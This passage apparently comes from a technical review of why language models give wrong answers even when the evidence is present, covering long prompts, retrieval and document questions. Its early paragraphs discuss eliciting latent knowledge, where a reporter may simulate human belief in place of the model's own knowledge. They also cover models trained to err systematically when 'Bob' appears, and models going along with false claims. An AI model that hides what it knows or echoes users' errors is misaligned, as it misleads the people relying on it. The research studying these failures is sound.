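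An obvious method is to add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions using the prediction model's internal states, and to train it on situations simple enough for people to judge. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training: a "direct translator", which puts what the model represents into human terms, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and people cannot provide correct training answers for those cases.

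Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. "Latent" means hidden from the person asking, whether or not the AI system can observe it. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable, whether or not it is true. They prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. Probes read internal states, so the theorem does not directly rule them out. But a probe trained on human judgements could have the same problem and learn what people would believe instead of what the system considers most probable.

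The passage-location experiments add simple cases in which researchers can check a probe against the truth. For key-value pairs in particular, they show that a model can answer wrongly even when its hidden states contain the relevant information. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tests this more closely by training models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes usually still recovered the correct answer, especially in the middle layers, where the location signal for mid-prompt documents was also strongest. The best method closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, though the researchers again had the correct answers.

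The location of a passage is much easier to elicit than tampering in the vault. The passage is in the prompt, so a person can check its location by reading the text, and researchers have correct labels even for the questions the model gets wrong. The location is also a number, whereas the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its 2021 report describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Because a careful reader would always identify the right passage, these experiments cannot show whether a probe would follow the truth or human opinion if the two diverged.

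The experiments also provide no evidence that a model intends to withhold anything. Accuracy changes with the position of a passage or the format of a question, and a model that answers "1" for almost every word is not concealing the other counts. In *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of 300 false claims when it saw them alone, but went along with 259 of those 289 when they were part of a routine writing task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 297 and went along with 92 of them. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, so the models may have left out the corrections because they were following it.

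## Errors that remain when the evidence has already been found

Nearly all the experiments so far used small open models. With commercial models, outside researchers can usually only change the prompt and examine the output. They can supply the evidence on its own, surround it with irrelevant text, or record which documents the model opens, and then count the errors that remain.

The strongest current models lose only a few points when given the right pages along with a few irrelevant ones, but they lose much more when they have to search a long project history. Even when given only the evidence, they lose about a fifth of the marks on questions about documents.

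### The same evidence in a longer prompt

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the evidence needed to solve a problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. The four tasks were adding three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming problems (HumanEval).

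To check that a model could still find the evidence, the researchers had it recite the evidence and the question in a separate run, and counted only exact copies as correct. They then replaced the filler essays with spaces, which distract less. In the strictest version, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which stayed as far apart as before. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results with 30,000 tokens of filler.

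| Task | Accuracy without filler | Change with essays | Change with spaces | Change with masked filler | Exact recitation with essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | 83.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | 89.0% |
| Multiple choice | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | 97.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | 89.2% |

The clearest result is on the multiple-choice problems. Llama recited 97.0% of them exactly with or without the essays, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0% when the essays were added. By the same arithmetic that set a lower limit for the probes, at least 95% of its errors with essays were on problems it could recite. Many of those errors are unrelated to length, since the model already got 36.8% of the problems wrong without the essays.

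Du and colleagues summarise the drop as 13.9% to 85%. The upper figure is Llama's drop on variable sums with essays as filler, so it includes the effect of distracting text. With the filler masked, Llama and Mistral-7B dropped by 8 to 50 points. Variable sums also still require some search, because a model that has found the list has to pick three variables out of 50.

The recitation check shows that a model can find the evidence when told to copy it, but the model may still have failed to find it while solving the problem. In *RecaLLM* (2026), models did much worse at looking up a value in a long list when they first had to solve a mathematics problem to learn which key to look up, although they still solved the mathematics well.

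Masking removes the competing text but keeps the distance between evidence and question. Du and colleagues also removed that distance by placing the evidence directly before the question and the spaces before both. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17, so distance alone does not explain the drop either.

The three commercial models in the study did better, although the researchers tested them only with spaces as filler and did not check their recitation. With 30,000 filler tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 7.0 points on any task and Gemini 2.0 at most 3.9. A Claude Sonnet model lost about 5 or 6 points on three tasks but 67.6 on multiple choice, which left it at 14.6%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of its replies were probably refusals or in the wrong format.

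As a remedy, Du and colleagues then had the model recite the relevant evidence and answer from that copy in a new, short prompt. On school math problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also gained 5.6 points with no filler, so the benefit did not come only from shortening the prompt. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two tests with documents. These gains do not show what went wrong the first time, because the model answers from a fresh copy of the evidence, as it does when a key and its value are restated near the question.

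Irrelevant text still affects some newer models, possibly for a different reason. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put Shakespeare's plays before olympiad mathematics problems, so the models did not need to search the added text for evidence. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell only from 82.8% to 80.3%, but that of the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and it wrote about half as much reasoning.

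The shorter reasoning seems to contain fewer checks. Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from pieces of reasoning and had a model continue them. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of filler in the prompt, compared with 21% without filler. So a model can make more errors in a long prompt because it stops checking its work, even if it has read the problem correctly.

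### A bias towards yes or no

Some errors come from the final choice between two answers. Sainath (2026), in *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, gave Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2 models logic questions with irrelevant text between the premises and the question. To separate the effect of the premises from a general preference for "Yes" or "No", Sainath compared each prompt with a control of the same length and format that lacked the evidence:

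effect of evidence = (Yes logit − No logit with evidence) − (Yes logit − No logit in the control)

As an invented example, suppose a model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" is −0.5 with the evidence and −2.0 in the control. The evidence raises the difference by 1.5, but the model still answers "No". If the premises imply "Yes", the model has used them, but its bias towards "No" has outweighed them.

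The evidence had almost no influence on the decision in the early layers, and its influence rose sharply only in the late ones. This fits the logit-lens results for Llama-3-8B and has the same limitation, which is that earlier layers may hold the information in another form.

Sainath then adjusted the decision rule to correct for the bias. This raised accuracy on several types of inference to between 0.83 and 0.93 in the "oracle" condition, which usually means that the model is given the evidence it needs. Many apparent failures of logic there therefore came from a misplaced threshold, like the one that made models misjudge valid statements in the experiments on hidden knowledge.

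The size of the correction depended on whether the evidence was at the front, middle or end of the prompt, or spread throughout it. A single adjustment would not fix every prompt, so choosing the right one may require knowing where the evidence is.

### Document questions with the right pages supplied

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested current commercial models on real PDF documents. Annotators wrote 15,000 questions about charts, tables and complex page layouts, and marked the pages that contain the evidence. Nine models answered 1,452 of these questions under several conditions. One of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded all the answers, giving half marks for partly correct ones. When GPT-5.5 regraded a sample, the two graders agreed on 88.9% of the answers. The table shows the scores of four models.

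| Model | No document | Marked pages only | Three retrieved pages | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 70.5% | 51.7% | 46.1% |

Documents longer than eight pages went to the models in batches, so the last column does not measure performance on a single long prompt.

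These conditions allow a fairer comparison than accuracy alone. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measures how much of the benefit of the evidence survives when it comes with other material:

share recovered = (score in context − score without evidence) / (score with evidence alone − score without evidence)

With three retrieved pages, Claude Opus 5.5 recovers 89% of the benefit and Gemini 2.5 Flash 68%. In the 2023 experiment with 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo recovered −7% when the target passage came tenth, because it did slightly worse than with no passages.

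A low share can mean that the search tool missed a page or that the model misused a page it had. Sourati and colleagues separated these cases, leaving out the chart questions, whose documents have only one page. On the 886 questions where the three retrieved pages included all the evidence, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than they did with the marked pages alone. On the 153 questions where a page of evidence was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower.

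Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro lost 25.9 and 19.9 points even when all the evidence was present. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but extracted the wrong value. Both Gemini models date from 2025 and the Claude and GPT models from 2026, so the difference between them may reflect progress over time and is weak evidence about Google's current models. The search tools also differed, so the models did not all see the same irrelevant pages.

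When a model cites the right page but gives the wrong value, the error may be a readout failure or a failed search within the page. A financial table can contain hundreds of numbers, and the page citation does not show whether the model found the right row and column.

The errors that the strongest models make even when given only the marked pages are a larger problem for them than the irrelevant pages. Tables from financial reports were hardest, with an average score of 28.9% across the nine models. Adding a human transcription of the relevant tables raised GPT-5.4's score on these questions from 27.7% to 68.5%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in reading the page image, although the transcription also showed the model which tables were relevant.

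### Searching project histories and the web

Finding the evidence is harder when it is scattered. *Taking the Pulse of Enterprise Workflows* (Ding, Ai and colleagues, 2026) introduced PULSE, a set of 1,573 questions about 30 synthetic project histories made up of chats, meetings, documents and code changes. A typical question asks which of an employee's promises are still open on a given date. The answer may depend on a promise in a chat and a later code change that fulfilled it.

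Most answers are lists, which the researchers score by F1. This measure combines precision, the share of listed items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that the model lists:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If two promises are open and the model lists four, including those two, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is about 67%. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same questions with increasing amounts of help.

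| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Tools for searching the history | 31.4 |
| The full history up to the date | 52.9 |
| Only the records needed as evidence | 66.9 |
| The same records and a summary of the project's state | 78.1 |

With search tools, the model retrieved only about half of the needed records. Supplying the full history raised the score by 21.5 points, and removing the irrelevant records added another 14.0. So most of the gap between using search tools and being given only the relevant records comes from failing to retrieve the evidence or to pick it out from irrelevant records.

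The last step, which gave the model a summary of the project state, added 11.2 points without any new evidence. In one example, the records showed that an employee had kept one promise and not another, but the model marked both as complete until it received the summary. However, the gain exaggerates what better reasoning could achieve, because Ding and colleagues derived the correct answers from the same project state.

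A model searching the web may never open a relevant page that appears in its results. *Question's Gambit* (2026) traces 79 wrong answers by GPT-5.5. The search failed to return a relevant document in only three cases. In 53, it returned one that the model neither opened nor cited, and in the other 23, the model opened or cited a relevant document.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, found that models also tend to search without opening pages when asked about facts that changed after their training. GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own web search, opened no page in 53.6% of the runs in which it searched. It still answered 93.5% of plain questions correctly, because the short extracts in the search results are often enough.

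Putting the page in the prompt removed many of the remaining errors. Gemma 4 31B accepted an outdated claim about a sports player in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, and in none when the prompt contained the page. The smaller Qwen3-8B still accepted such claims in 8 of 49 cases when the prompt contained the page, down from 16 when it had to find the page itself.

Walters and colleagues also applied the logit lens to open models, using prompts that contained both an outdated claim about a player's club and a page naming the new one. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the new club ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last layers. The same reversal occurred in gpt-oss-20b, while in Gemma the old club led throughout. The researchers did not change any activations, so they could not show what caused the reversal.

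### The balance of failures by task and model

VELD-QA and PULSE both compare a model's score when it relies on a search with its score when it is given only the evidence. The table divides the difference into two parts: the loss from evidence the search missed, and the loss from errors the model makes when the evidence is present but mixed with other material.

| Test | Model | Score with evidence alone | Due to missed evidence | Due to other material |
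|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELD-QA | GPT-5.4 | 78.8% | 63% | 37% |
| VELD-QA | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 70.5% and 74.0% | 12–17% | 83–88% |
| PULSE | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.9 (F1) | 61% | 39% |

The division for VELD-QA leaves out chart questions, which the scores include. The division for PULSE counts the gain from supplying the full history as the loss from missed evidence.

Missed evidence accounts for most of the difference in the two GPT models, but in the two older Gemini models most of it comes from errors made with the evidence present. In the web searches that *Question's Gambit* traces, GPT-5.5 made 71% of its errors before it had opened or cited a relevant document.

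The third column shows that a perfect search would still leave many errors. Small models have more basic difficulties with a passage that contains the answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) uses automatic rules to classify 2,588 such failures in four models with at most 7 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of the failures were replies that had no meaningful overlap with the passage and so gave no sign that the model had found the answer.

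None of the tests on commercial models examined hidden states. Sainath and Walters and colleagues examined the internals of open models only. When a commercial model has the right page but gives the wrong value, we cannot tell from the output whether its hidden states contained the correct one.
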